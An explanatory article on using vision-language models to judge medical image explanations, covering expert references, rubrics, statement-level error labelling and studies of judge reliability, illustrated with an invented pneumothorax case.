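# Vision-language models as judges of medical explanations: rubrics, reliability and bias

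## What the judge is asked to do

A vision-language model, often also called a multimodal large language model, is a language model that takes images as well as text. In the usual design, one neural network turns the image into a long list of numbers, and a language model processes those numbers together with the words of a question and writes its reply piece by piece. The reply can include reasoning as well as an answer. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked models to read breast X-rays and got back a category, a confidence score and a sentence of reasoning. An explanation is this kind of reasoning, written as free text, in which a model states what the image shows and why this supports its answer.

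A model can give a good answer but explain it badly, so the explanation also has to be checked. A clinician can score it, but increasingly a second model, called the judge, does this instead. The explanation being scored is called the candidate. The judge often has an expert reference to compare it with, which is an explanation that a clinician wrote or approved.

### An invented case

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a right pneumothorax, which is air between the right lung and the chest wall. The case is invented. The question asks what the image shows. The expert reference names a pleural line (the thin visible edge of the partly collapsed lung), absent lung markings beyond that line (the shadows of blood vessels, which stop where the lung stops) and no shift of the windpipe. The candidate model answers "right pneumothorax", which is correct, and makes five statements in support:

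1. A pleural line is visible.
2. Lung markings are absent beyond it.
3. The windpipe is shifted to the left.
4. A rib is fractured.
5. This is therefore a tension pneumothorax needing immediate decompression.

The pleural line and the absent markings are real findings, and both appear in the reference. The third statement is false because the windpipe has not moved. The rib fracture is also real, but the clinician who wrote the reference left it out.

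The last statement is harder to mark because it draws a reasonable inference from a wrong finding. In a tension pneumothorax, trapped air builds up pressure and pushes the windpipe towards the opposite side, and a doctor has to let the air out at once with a needle or a tube. The windpipe had not shifted to the left in this case, so acting on the statement could mean putting a needle in a patient's chest unnecessarily.

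### Right answers with wrong explanations

Anyone who marked only this candidate's answer would give it full marks. Real models often produce such cases. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave 207 image quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input. It chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. Physicians then checked its explanations and found a flaw in 35.5% of those that accompanied correct answers. Misread images were the most common flaw (27.2% of the correct answers), followed by faulty reasoning (12.4%) and faulty medical knowledge (8.9%).

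Misread images are still the main problem in the models that have replaced GPT-4V. For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts manually reviewed 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases. They found errors in 44 steps, and about three quarters of those errors were misreadings of an image.

A model can get the answer right while getting the image wrong, sometimes because the question gives the answer away. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six sets of test questions, three of them medical, and four leading models of the time kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The models also confidently described images they had not been given. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports a similar test with blank images, in which accuracy fell by roughly 25% and the score for the quality of the reasoning fell further, by 30–51%. Similarly, many models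 in *DrVD-Bench* (2025) did better at naming the diagnosis than at the tasks about the lesion that should support it.

Models also tend to report findings that a diagnosis would lead them to expect. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, paired real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of skin, hands and faces. In the mismatched pairs, the photograph had little to do with the disease suggested by the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon invented a clinically significant finding in 25–37.5% of those photographs when shown them alone, and in 45–57.5% when shown the X-ray as well. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark, then called it bruising when it was paired with an X-ray that suggested an injury. A shifted windpipe described in a candidate that leads to a diagnosis of "tension pneumothorax" could easily be an error of this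 kind.

Marking only the answer can reward the worse explanation. Nam and colleagues give an example in which two small open models read the same mammogram. The correct category was 0, meaning that the assessment is incomplete. One model chose category 0 and got credit, although its explanation described a normal breast, which belongs in category 1. The other also described a normal breast but chose category 1, which matched its description, and was marked wrong. In *ClinEdge*, a test built on 32 real patient cases, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) had graders check responses by hand and fail any that reached the right option by misreading the image.

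### Why clinicians cannot score everything

Grading by hand takes many clinicians. Sharma and colleagues had one orthopaedic surgeon grade 224 responses and nineteen other physicians review the grades. Jin and colleagues recruited nine physicians, but cost and time limited them to one physician per question.

The best timings come from text-only work. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a project in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patient records. This took 1,618 hours, or a little over seven minutes of clinician time per statement. At that rate the pneumothorax candidate would take more than half an hour, though one X-ray is probably quicker to check than a whole patient record. In another study the review describes, physicians needed about ten minutes to score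 a summary and a model judge needed 22 seconds. Developers have to score a model's explanations again each time they change the model, so the time saved accumulates.

Older automatic metrics are fast enough, but they compare wording. BLEU counts how many of the candidate's words and short phrases appear in the reference, and ROUGE mainly does the reverse. "The windpipe is shifted" and "the windpipe is not shifted" differ by one word, so a dangerous error barely lowers the score, while a correct finding in different words scores very low. In a text-only example from Genovese and colleagues, two systems for writing clinical notes got nearly identical scores on the automatic metrics, although human readers saw far more contradictions about age, gender and body parts in one system's notes.

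### What goes in and what comes out

A judge is usually an ordinary general-purpose model with written instructions. Those instructions, the prompt, can include any of the following:

- the question, with whatever patient details came with it
- the image
- the candidate, or two candidates if the judge is to compare them
- the expert reference
- a rubric, which is the written set of criteria with the rules for scoring each

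Judging is called reference-based when the judge receives an expert reference and reference-free when it does not. Some designs also give the judge other material, such as clinical guidelines or parts of the patient's record. These inputs limit what the judge can check. The false windpipe statement contradicts the reference, so a judge could catch it without seeing the X-ray, but it would need the image to confirm the rib fracture.

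Designers also decide what to withhold from the judge. Banerjee and colleagues wanted scores for the photograph findings only, so they first used an extraction step to remove the X-ray description and the diagnosis from each response. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored what was left. Otherwise, the judge might have counted a diagnosis elsewhere in the response as something the model had seen in the photograph.

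The output takes one of three main forms. Most often it is a score for each criterion, that is, for each quality, such as logical correctness or hallucination. For the pneumothorax candidate, a judge might return 4 out of 5 for logical correctness and 2 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. Some prompts combine several qualities in one score. *MedReaMM* (2026) gives the judge the model's reasoning and a reference line of reasoning from a published article, and has it return a rating from 1 ("Inadequate") to 5 ("Excellent"). The rating covers logical flow, medical accuracy and completeness, with the correctness of the diagnosis secondary. A reader who saw a 3 on such a scale would know that something was wrong with the pneumothorax explanation, but not that the error concerned the windpipe.

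A judge can instead return a preference between two explanations. Suppose a second explanation of the same X-ray mentions only the pleural line and the absent markings. It contains no error, but it also misses the fracture. The judge must pick the better explanation or, if the prompt allows, declare a tie.

In the remaining form, the judge answers yes or no for each rubric item. An item is a single requirement, often written for one case, such as "states that the windpipe is not shifted". *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a test on images of rare anatomical variants, uses nearly the simplest version possible. The judge, GPT-5, is given the variant in the image and the tested model's short answer and explanation, and must reply with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". Banerjee and colleagues used two such decisions for each photograph: whether the response described a significant abnormality that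 was absent, and whether it missed one that was present.

### From text judges to image judges

The use of models as judges began with text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. They called human evaluation the gold standard but found it "exceptionally slow and costly". They described three ways to use a model as the judge: have it compare two answers, have it grade a single answer, or give it a reference solution to grade against. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

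The same paper contains an early argument for giving the judge a reference solution. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

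Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to images in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They collected 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction, mostly from everyday photographs, charts, mathematics and similar material. Several models wrote responses, and eleven models judged responses by scoring them from 1 to 5, choosing between two, or ranking a batch. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgments for comparison.

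The judges did best when choosing between two responses. GPT-4V picked the same winner as the humans in 77.3% of comparisons without ties, and in 63.6% when ties were possible. Scores were compared using correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation with human scores was 0.49 for GPT-4V and 0.30 for Google's Gemini, partly because Gemini gave almost everything about 4 out of 5. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first step in measuring image judges, and lists later test sets that added harder cases, expert subjects, audio and video.

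Healthcare researchers started using model judges late, but their use then grew very quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found 134 studies that used a model judge. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The largest group, 54 studies, concerned clinical decisions such as diagnosis and triage. Two thirds of the studies used OpenAI's models as judges. Studies that compared the judge with human experts commonly reported the plain rate of agreement, a correlation, or Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

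A separate group, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), used different databases and selection rules and included 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. In 42 of them the judge mainly scored one output at a time, and in seven it compared two. Radiology was the most common single specialty but accounted for only six studies, so most of what researchers know about medical judges comes from outside imaging.

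## What an expert reference can and cannot settle

When a judge compares a candidate with an expert reference, its score can seem to answer three questions at once. Does the candidate agree with the reference? Is it correct, meaning that its statements are true of this image and this patient? And is it complete, meaning that it includes everything a clinician would need? In the pneumothorax case the answers differ:

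| Statement | Compared with the reference | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pleural line is visible | Agrees | Yes |
| 2. Lung markings are absent beyond it | Agrees | Yes |
| 3. The windpipe is shifted to the left | Contradicts it | No |
| 4. A rib is fractured | Not mentioned there | Yes |
| 5. This is a tension pneumothorax | Not mentioned, but conflicts with the unshifted windpipe | No |

The candidate is correct to report the rib fracture, even though the reference doesn't mention it. Completeness, however, is judged over the whole explanation. The candidate is incomplete relative to the reference because it reports only two of the reference's three findings and gets the windpipe wrong. The reference is also incomplete, since it omits the rib fracture shown on the X-ray.

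Some recent tests score these qualities separately. In *HealMed* (2026), a text-only test in several languages, the judge scores alignment with the reference, agreement with clinical consensus, completeness, appropriateness and safety. The overall score is the average of all five, so it doesn't show which of them was low. *Med-CMR* (2025), which uses images, scores visual accuracy separately from correctness against the reference answer. But its judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, cannot take images, so it has to score visual accuracy from text.

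### The argument for using a reference

The argument for scoring explanations by their closeness to a reference needs four premises:

1. The reference is right.
2. The reference is complete.
3. No other good explanation would differ from it in substance.
4. The judge can recognise the same content in different words, and scores accordingly.

If all four held, a candidate that agreed with the reference would be correct and complete, and one that disagreed would be flawed. The judge would only have to compare two texts, and would need neither the image nor much medical knowledge.

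Although the rest of this section explains why none of the premises is safe, references often help, as one did in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ran a much larger test with text-only judges on general tasks. Eleven open models each chose the better of two responses, and accuracy was measured by how often their choices matched those of human annotators. Average accuracy was 73.7% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt and 79.1% when the prompt included a reference from GPT-4o. Weak judges gained the most. One of the smallest improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while the best improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

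The instructions mattered as much as the reference. Two older prompts that supplied a reference but little advice on how to use it gave only 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy.

### If the reference is wrong

Clinicians make mistakes. If the reference in the running example had wrongly described a shifted windpipe, a judge that followed it would reward the candidate's most dangerous error.

Judges do not always follow the reference, though. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-only judges on general-knowledge questions. They replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one, wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and another to match the altered one, and told the judges to mark by the reference supplied. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in marking by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the wrong answer was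 a random one of the same type; a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Across the judges, the worst failures were rejections of candidates that matched the altered reference.

The drop seems to come from the judge's own knowledge, since it almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that agreed with that knowledge. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. GPT-5 followed the reference much more closely and never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

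It is unclear whether a judge in medicine should override the reference or follow it. A judge that overrides the reference might credit a correct answer when the clinician made a mistake, but it might also reject an unusual diagnosis that the clinician got right. A judge that follows the reference carries every error in it into the scores. If newer judges behave like GPT-5, checking the references matters more than it used to. Lee and colleagues used questions with short factual answers, so a judge may behave differently with a long explanation in which only one finding is in dispute.

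### If the reference leaves something out

The clinician who wrote the pneumothorax reference may have left out the rib fracture because the question seemed to be about the lung. If an explanation mentions the fracture, a judge without the image can only guess whether to penalise the statement, ignore it, or credit it because rib fractures often accompany a pneumothorax.

The wording of the prompt often decides which guess the judge makes. The best prompt in Shi and colleagues told the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That suits a chatbot that pads its answers, but here it would lower the candidate's score for reporting a real injury. *LoMeVQA* (2026), a test on medical images taken at different times, gives its judge the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, but not the image. The judge returns a score from 0 to 10 that partly reflects "hallucination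 control". Without the image, it cannot tell an invented fracture from a real one that the clinician did not write down.

References can also contain more than an answer needs. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic scoring for medical answers, includes a judge's reasoning about an answer for a patient whose wound on the sole of the foot had reopened. The candidate answer advised keeping the wound clean and covered, reducing friction and seeing a doctor if it got worse. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, found no incorrect advice but gave half marks because the references also suggested possible diagnoses and specific treatments such as salicylic acid. A good answer may need those details, but a clinician's answer contains what that clinician chose to mention and doesn't mark which parts are essential.

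One remedy is to have the clinician mark each finding in the reference as required or optional. The judge can also give a separate verdict for statements the reference does not cover, so that someone can check them against the image.

### Several references instead of one

Two radiologists could explain the same pneumothorax quite differently and both be right, so giving the judge several references should help, because a sound candidate then has more chances to match one. Yim and colleagues tested this on real questions from patients, using three English and three Chinese collections with 16,041 expert judgments in all. The wound care and dermatology collections exist in both languages and include photographs, while the others are text-only. Each question in the image collections has at least two answers from medical professionals, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat supplied the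 candidates.

For the English image collections, two dermatologists rated the dermatology answers, and two doctors in general surgery and emergency medicine rated the wound-care answers. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for factual accuracy, completeness, relevance, writing style and overall quality, and flagged disagreement. They could see the references but did not have to follow them. For the Chinese answers, a single rater with a medical degree but no residency training scored whether each answer was factually consistent with the references. The English figures therefore compare the judge with clinicians' views of quality, while the Chinese figures compare it with one person's view of whether the answers agree with the references.

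The researchers then gave the judges three, two, one or no references for the English questions. The figures below are correlations with the clinicians' overall ratings, averaged over three standard ways of calculating a correlation:

| Collection and judge | Three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound care, GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Wound care, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
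| Dermatology, GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Dermatology, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

In wound care every extra reference helped, but in dermatology the first more than doubled the correlation and the others added little or nothing. Yim and colleagues suspect that the dermatology references varied too much. Many came from an online forum, and the researchers had added two answers per question from board-certified dermatologists.

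Two design features complicate the last column. Judges without a reference received the photographs, but the prompt for judges with references has no place for an image. The column therefore compares a reference with a photograph, and gives little evidence of what a judge would do with both. The clinicians could also read the references while rating, which may have drawn their ratings towards the references and made references look more useful than they are.

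Even the best correlation in the table is modest, and the rating scale may be part of the reason. The judge had to give 0 for an incomplete answer that might contain incorrect advice, 0.5 for an incomplete answer with partly correct advice, and 1 for a complete and correct one. The pneumothorax candidate, which covers a lot but contains a dangerous error, fits none of these. The resulting score correlated more with clinicians' ratings of factual accuracy than with their ratings of completeness. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.29 in wound care, and 0.32 and 0.23 in dermatology.

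### Clinicians' own answers as candidates

Yim and colleagues also tested whether good answers resemble one another. In the wound-care collection, they removed one clinician's answer from the references and had the judge score it against the other two. If the reference were the only good explanation, the removed answers should have scored close to 1.

As the judge, GPT-4o gave the clinicians' answers an average score of 0.55 and its own answers 0.61. Human experts ranked them in the opposite order, giving the clinicians 0.98 and GPT-4o 0.86. The disagreement was larger in Chinese, where the judge gave the clinicians 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.78, while the human experts gave the clinicians 0.98 and GPT-4o 0.66.

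Part of the reversal may come from the set-up. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with all three references, which gave them one more chance to match than the clinicians' answers had. The judge was also scoring its own model's answers, so self-preference may have raised their scores. Self-preference cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also scored slightly higher in English on the word-matching metrics BLEU and ROUGE. Either the third reference helped or GPT-4o's phrasing was closer to the typical answer than any one clinician's.

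The clinicians' low score is harder to dismiss. Fellow experts accepted nearly all of their answers, but the judge gave those answers little more than half marks. A developer whose model scored 0.55 on this test might think it mediocre, even though practising clinicians would have scored no better.

These judges are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the held-out test with 2026 models. One entry to a wound-care competition, *Mined Prompting and Metadata-Guided Generation for Wound Care Visual Question Answering* (2025), still reports scores from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini and GPT-4o alongside human ratings. Later studies of other questions give mixed results. *Med-CMR* reports correlations of about 0.8 between its judge and human annotators, but these are for ranking three models' responses, which is easier than scoring each response by itself. *HealMed* compared judge and expert scores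 on 45 responses per language. Concordance, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese.

### References that a model drafted

To save clinicians' time, some developers have a model draft the references for clinicians to correct. Shen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Dermatology MLLMs*, did this for 4,000 photographs of skin disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro first described what was visible, with instructions not to suggest a diagnosis. A second model received this description and the correct diagnosis, and wrote out how an expert might reason from broad category to specific disease. Dermatologists then scored each text from 0 to 5 on accuracy, safety, medical groundedness, clinical coverage, reasoning coherence and description precision, and revised it until it scored 5 on all six.

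The researchers built two judges from this material. In DermBench, which is reference-based, a language model receives the candidate and the finished reference, but not the photograph, and scores the candidate on the six criteria. DermEval is a small reference-free vision-language model that receives the photograph and the candidate and returns a written critique with six scores.

DermEval learned from 2,000 of the perfect references and 2,000 flawed texts that dermatologists had scored. In the first stage of training it learned to write critiques in a fixed format with the scores in known places. In the second stage it wrote its own critiques, another model extracted the scores, and a reward measured how close they came to the dermatologists':

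reward = −(average of the squared differences between DermEval's scores and the dermatologists')

Suppose DermEval gives 4 on every criterion, and the dermatologist agrees on four of them but gives 3 for accuracy and 2 for safety. The squared differences are 1 and 4, so the reward, averaged over all six criteria, is −5/6, or about −0.83. Training compares this with a running average of recent rewards. If that average is −1.5, training makes DermEval more likely to write similar critiques, and if it is −0.5, less likely.

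For the test, nine models described 500 new photographs, and dermatologists scored all 4,500 texts. The average difference between judge and dermatologist, in points on the scale from 0 to 5, was:

| Criterion | DermBench (with reference) | DermEval (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Medical groundedness | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Clinical coverage | 0.46 | 0.15 |
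| Reasoning coherence | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Description precision | 0.38 | 0.15 |

These averages look small, though small averages can hide large errors on individual cases. DermBench did best on accuracy and worst on coverage, as one would expect if a single reference works well for checking the diagnosis but poorly for judging how much else an explanation should mention. DermEval did better on every criterion, but it was trained on dermatologists' scores, while the DermBench judge had only a prompt, so the comparison does not show that judges do better without references. A fair test would train two judges on the same scores and give only one of them the reference.

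Model-drafted references could also favour candidates that write like the drafting model. Dermatologists correct errors when they edit a draft, but they have little reason to change the order, vocabulary or choice of findings if it is already correct. One of the nine candidate models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a close relative of the model that described the photographs for the references. On DermBench, it scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini on accuracy (3.14 versus 3.13) and lower on description precision (4.34 versus 4.48). These scores are only weak evidence against bias, because dermatologists might have put GPT-4o-mini further ahead. A better test would check whether DermBench overrates Gemini's texts more than the other models' texts, but the published errors pool all nine models.

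Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this way of making references can introduce bias, and they plan to have several editors work without seeing one another's changes. *DermoGPT* (2026), another dermatology project, also had experts rate and revise drafts from Gemini.

Text-only work in clinical genetics gives some reason to think that an explanation's style affects whether a judge finds that it matches an expert's. In *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) had models read scientific papers and decide what kind of evidence each gave about whether a genetic variant causes a disease. A judge then compared the models' explanations with those of expert curators. Even when GPT-4o had classified the evidence correctly, the judge found that its explanation matched the curator's only 48.6% of the time. With 30 of the curators' classifications and explanations in its prompt, this rose to 70.4%. The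 two other models tested gained only about three points each. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have picked up the curators' style, which would make a match more likely. It may also have learned what curators look for.

### Adding the source evidence

Queen and colleagues used a judge to decide whether two explanations referred to the same piece of evidence and drew the same conclusion from it. They describe the result as correspondence to human interpretation "rather than absolute 'correctness'", since a model's reading might be valid even if the curator did not share it.

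The researchers tried three versions of the judge. The first saw only the two explanations. The second also saw the task, including the variant, the disease and the type of evidence at issue. The third saw all of this and the full scientific paper. To choose a version, the researchers reviewed 40 explanations with the help of a medical trainee and compared the judges' decisions with their own.

Given only the two explanations, the judge recognised every true match but also accepted 62.5% of the pairs that did not match. Adding details of the task lowered this false acceptance rate to 55%. Adding the paper raised it back to 62.5%, and the judge also missed 15% of the true matches. There were so few explanations that a handful of decisions could account for the differences between versions. But all three versions accepted more than half of the mismatches, which seriously undermines the premise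 that a judge can recognise equivalent content.

Queen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the paper did not help. Its length may have distracted the judge, or the judge may have started checking whether the explanations were correct when its task was to check whether they matched.

In the pneumothorax case, the X-ray has the same role as the scientific paper. If the judge's task is to report agreement with the reference, "not mentioned" is the right verdict on the rib fracture, and the image could only lead the judge to a wrong one. The judge can credit the candidate for the fracture only if the prompt asks whether the statement is true and the judge can detect the fracture on the X-ray.

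## Judging logical correctness statement by statement

A judge can use an expert reference to confirm that the windpipe has not shifted, but not to decide whether the candidate reasoned badly in inferring a tension pneumothorax. In this case the inference was reasonable, and the candidate's mistake was in reading the image.

Logical correctness means that each conclusion follows from the findings and medical knowledge offered for it. Medical conclusions seldom follow with certainty, so a workable test is to assume the stated findings are real and ask whether a competent clinician would accept the conclusion based on them.

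### What logical correctness leaves open

The reasoning here is good, but its conclusion is false. A candidate can also reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. If it had written "a rib is fractured, so there must be a pneumothorax", both halves would be true of this patient, but the inference would be wrong because many people break a rib without air escaping around the lung. So a correct final answer is weak evidence of good logic, since a model can guess it. Fluent prose is even weaker evidence, because a model can put "therefore" between two unrelated sentences and the paragraph will still read smoothly.

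Logical correctness also differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A judge that reads only the text cannot establish faithfulness. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCBR, a system for breast images whose design allows an explanation to be logically correct without being faithful. One network takes the image and separately estimates the probability of cancer and of each finding on a fixed list, such as an irregular shape or a spiky margin. A language model then receives these estimates with a clinical guideline, and its instructions begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct".

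The resulting explanation presents the findings as grounds for the diagnosis, although the network never used its list of findings to make the diagnosis. Even if every inference in the explanation is sound, a judge can't tell from it how the network decided. Finding out would take experiments on the network itself, such as altering part of the image to see whether the diagnosis changes.

### How a radiologist separated findings from inferences

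To check MedCBR's explanations, a radiologist developed a rubric with three scores. The interpretation score is the share of listed findings that the explanation interprets correctly, for example by saying that a spiky margin raises the suspicion of cancer. The integration score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the explanation combines the findings coherently and resolves conflicts between them. An explanation that lists several suspicious findings but gives a benign overall impression might get 0.25. The third score is for the final category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. A wrong category still earns 0.8 if it points correctly towards benign or malignant disease.

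In the pneumothorax case, interpretation would cover what a shifted windpipe means, and integration would cover whether the shift, the pleural line and the absent markings together suggest tension. The candidate would do well on both, but none of the three scores measures whether the windpipe has shifted.

Harmanani and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In the table, each cell gives the result for ultrasound and then for mammography:

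| Model | Interpretation | Integration | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 35% / 45% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% | 30% / 42% |
| MedCBR | 95.4% / 95.2% | 98.3% / 87.5% | 82.5% / 78.7% |

MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5VL-7B reasoned almost perfectly about findings but missed more than half of the cancers. The researchers suspect that these models mention whichever findings make the explanation simple, even when the image does not support them. MedCBR, by contrast, had to reconcile the findings its network detected, which sometimes conflicted. One radiologist scored only 20 cases, so small differences between the rubric scores mean little, but the gap between logic and detection is too large to dismiss. A judge that scored only logic would reward a model for inventing findings that simplify its explanation.

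### Recording an error where it starts

Suppose another candidate correctly reports a central windpipe but still concludes that there is a tension pneumothorax. A judge giving a single score for reasoning might award both candidates 2 out of 5, because they reach the same dangerous conclusion. But the model that wrote the original candidate needs to read X-rays better, while the model that wrote the new one needs to learn what a central windpipe implies. A developer could not tell from the score which problem to work on.

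*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for what happened in the original candidate, where a step is valid in itself but rests on a false earlier step. To find such steps, a model first lists the earlier steps, or premises, that each step depends on. It then checks each step for errors of its own, testing the logic against those premises alone. A program then follows the links backwards and relabels any sound step that has a faulty premise.

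Applied to the pneumothorax explanation, with the image as the premise for each finding, the method gives this record:

| Statement | Rests on | True? | Follows? | Error to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pleural line | Image | Yes | – | None |
| 2. Absent lung markings | Image | Yes | – | None |
| 3. Shifted windpipe | Image | No | – | Misread image |
| 4. Rib fracture | Image | Yes | – | None |
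| 5. Tension pneumothorax | 1, 2 and 3 | No | Yes | Inherited from 3 |

The tension pneumothorax is still recorded as a false statement, and it is still the one that could lead a clinician to put a needle in the patient's chest. But the candidate has made only one error, and the record shows which statement contains it.

Models do not reliably make this distinction unprompted. Mukherjee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on faulty text-only solutions to school mathematics problems. Given the whole solution up to the step in question, it correctly labelled 13.2% of accumulation errors, which are steps that inherit an earlier mistake. When it first identified the premises and then judged each step against them, it labelled 44.9% correctly, and its accuracy on correct steps fell only from 95.8% to 94.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and another model supplied most of the reference labels, so the improvement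 is more informative than either percentage.

An alternative is to label premises and conclusions separately. The error scheme in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), also text-only, has separate categories for correct and wrong conclusions drawn from false premises.

The distinction affects what researchers can conclude about how errors spread. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, had GPT-5-mini judge each sentence of four models' explanations of medical images. They measured how far into an explanation the first invalid sentence came and what share of the later sentences were also invalid. In the pneumothorax case, the first failure is statement 3 of 5, so its position is 0.6. One of the two later statements is false, so the rate is 0.5.

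Explanations that went wrong earlier more often ended in a wrong answer. Among those with wrong answers, explanations that failed earlier also had more failures afterwards. Jung and colleagues describe this as a cascade, in which one early error causes others. However, their judge accepted a sentence only if it agreed with the reference reasoning or helped to reach the correct answer. A sound inference from a misread finding often does neither, so the judge counts it as another failure. The later failures may therefore be inherited errors, new errors or the result of a question that was hard throughout.

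### The procedure in MedThinkVQA

MedThinkVQA, the test introduced in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, is the fullest published example of statement-by-statement judging on medical images. Its cases come from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of radiology teaching cases. Each case has a short history, images with expert captions, a summary of the findings, a teaching discussion and a final diagnosis. The 720 test cases contain about eight images each. A candidate model sees the history and the images, chooses one of five diagnoses and explains its choice.

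The evaluation then has four parts:

1. **Splitting.** GPT-5-mini rewrites the explanation as a numbered list of statements, which the project calls steps. Each is a single sentence of up to about 30 words. The prompt forbids new facts, asks for an order that follows the reasoning, and turns a contrast such as "X, not Y" into separate steps.
2. **True or false.** GPT-5, as the judge, gives each step a verdict and a brief reason.
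3. **Critical or not.** The judge marks whether the step is critical to the final diagnosis.
4. **Error type.** A false step gets one or more of four labels. An image understanding error misreads or invents something visible. A clinical scenario error misstates the patient's history. A medical knowledge error contradicts general medical facts. A reasoning error starts from correctly stated facts and draws the wrong conclusion.

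The judge's prompt, printed in the appendix, contains the case title, history, experts' findings, discussion and all captions, but no images. The judge therefore compares each step with what experts wrote about the images. In the sample case that the appendix sets out field by field, the title is the diagnosis, so the prompt can also give the judge the answer.

The prompt also instructs the judge to ignore "reasoning quality" and to mark a step false only if it is clearly wrong, contradictory or impossible to infer reasonably. The true-or-false verdict therefore measures truth more than logic. "A rib is fractured, so there must be a pneumothorax" might well pass, because both halves are true. Only the reasoning label in the last part comes close to measuring logical correctness.

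*ClinHallu* (2026) instead sorts steps into visual recognition, knowledge recall and reasoning before judging each kind with its own prompt. The judge uses the images as evidence when it has them, and the prompt for visual steps gives the image priority over the reference. This setup makes the judge less likely to confuse misreading the windpipe in an image with making a bad inference, if the steps are sorted correctly.

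### What the judge found

GPT-5's own explanations for the full test set came to 6,425 steps, and GPT-5 as judge marked 1,509 of them false. The columns add up to more than 100% because a step can have several labels:

| Error type | All false steps (1,509) | Critical false steps (182) |
|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Reasoning | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Medical knowledge | 24.0% | 33.0% |
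| Clinical scenario | 12.7% | 12.1% |

The project concludes that misread images are the main problem, which holds for GPT-5 but less clearly for the three other models, each judged on 100 cases. For MedGemma-27B, 67% of false steps had an image label and 44% had a reasoning label. For InternVL3.5-14B, reasoning labels were slightly more common than image labels (57% against 51%), and for Qwen2.5-VL-32B the two were almost equal (56% and 55%).

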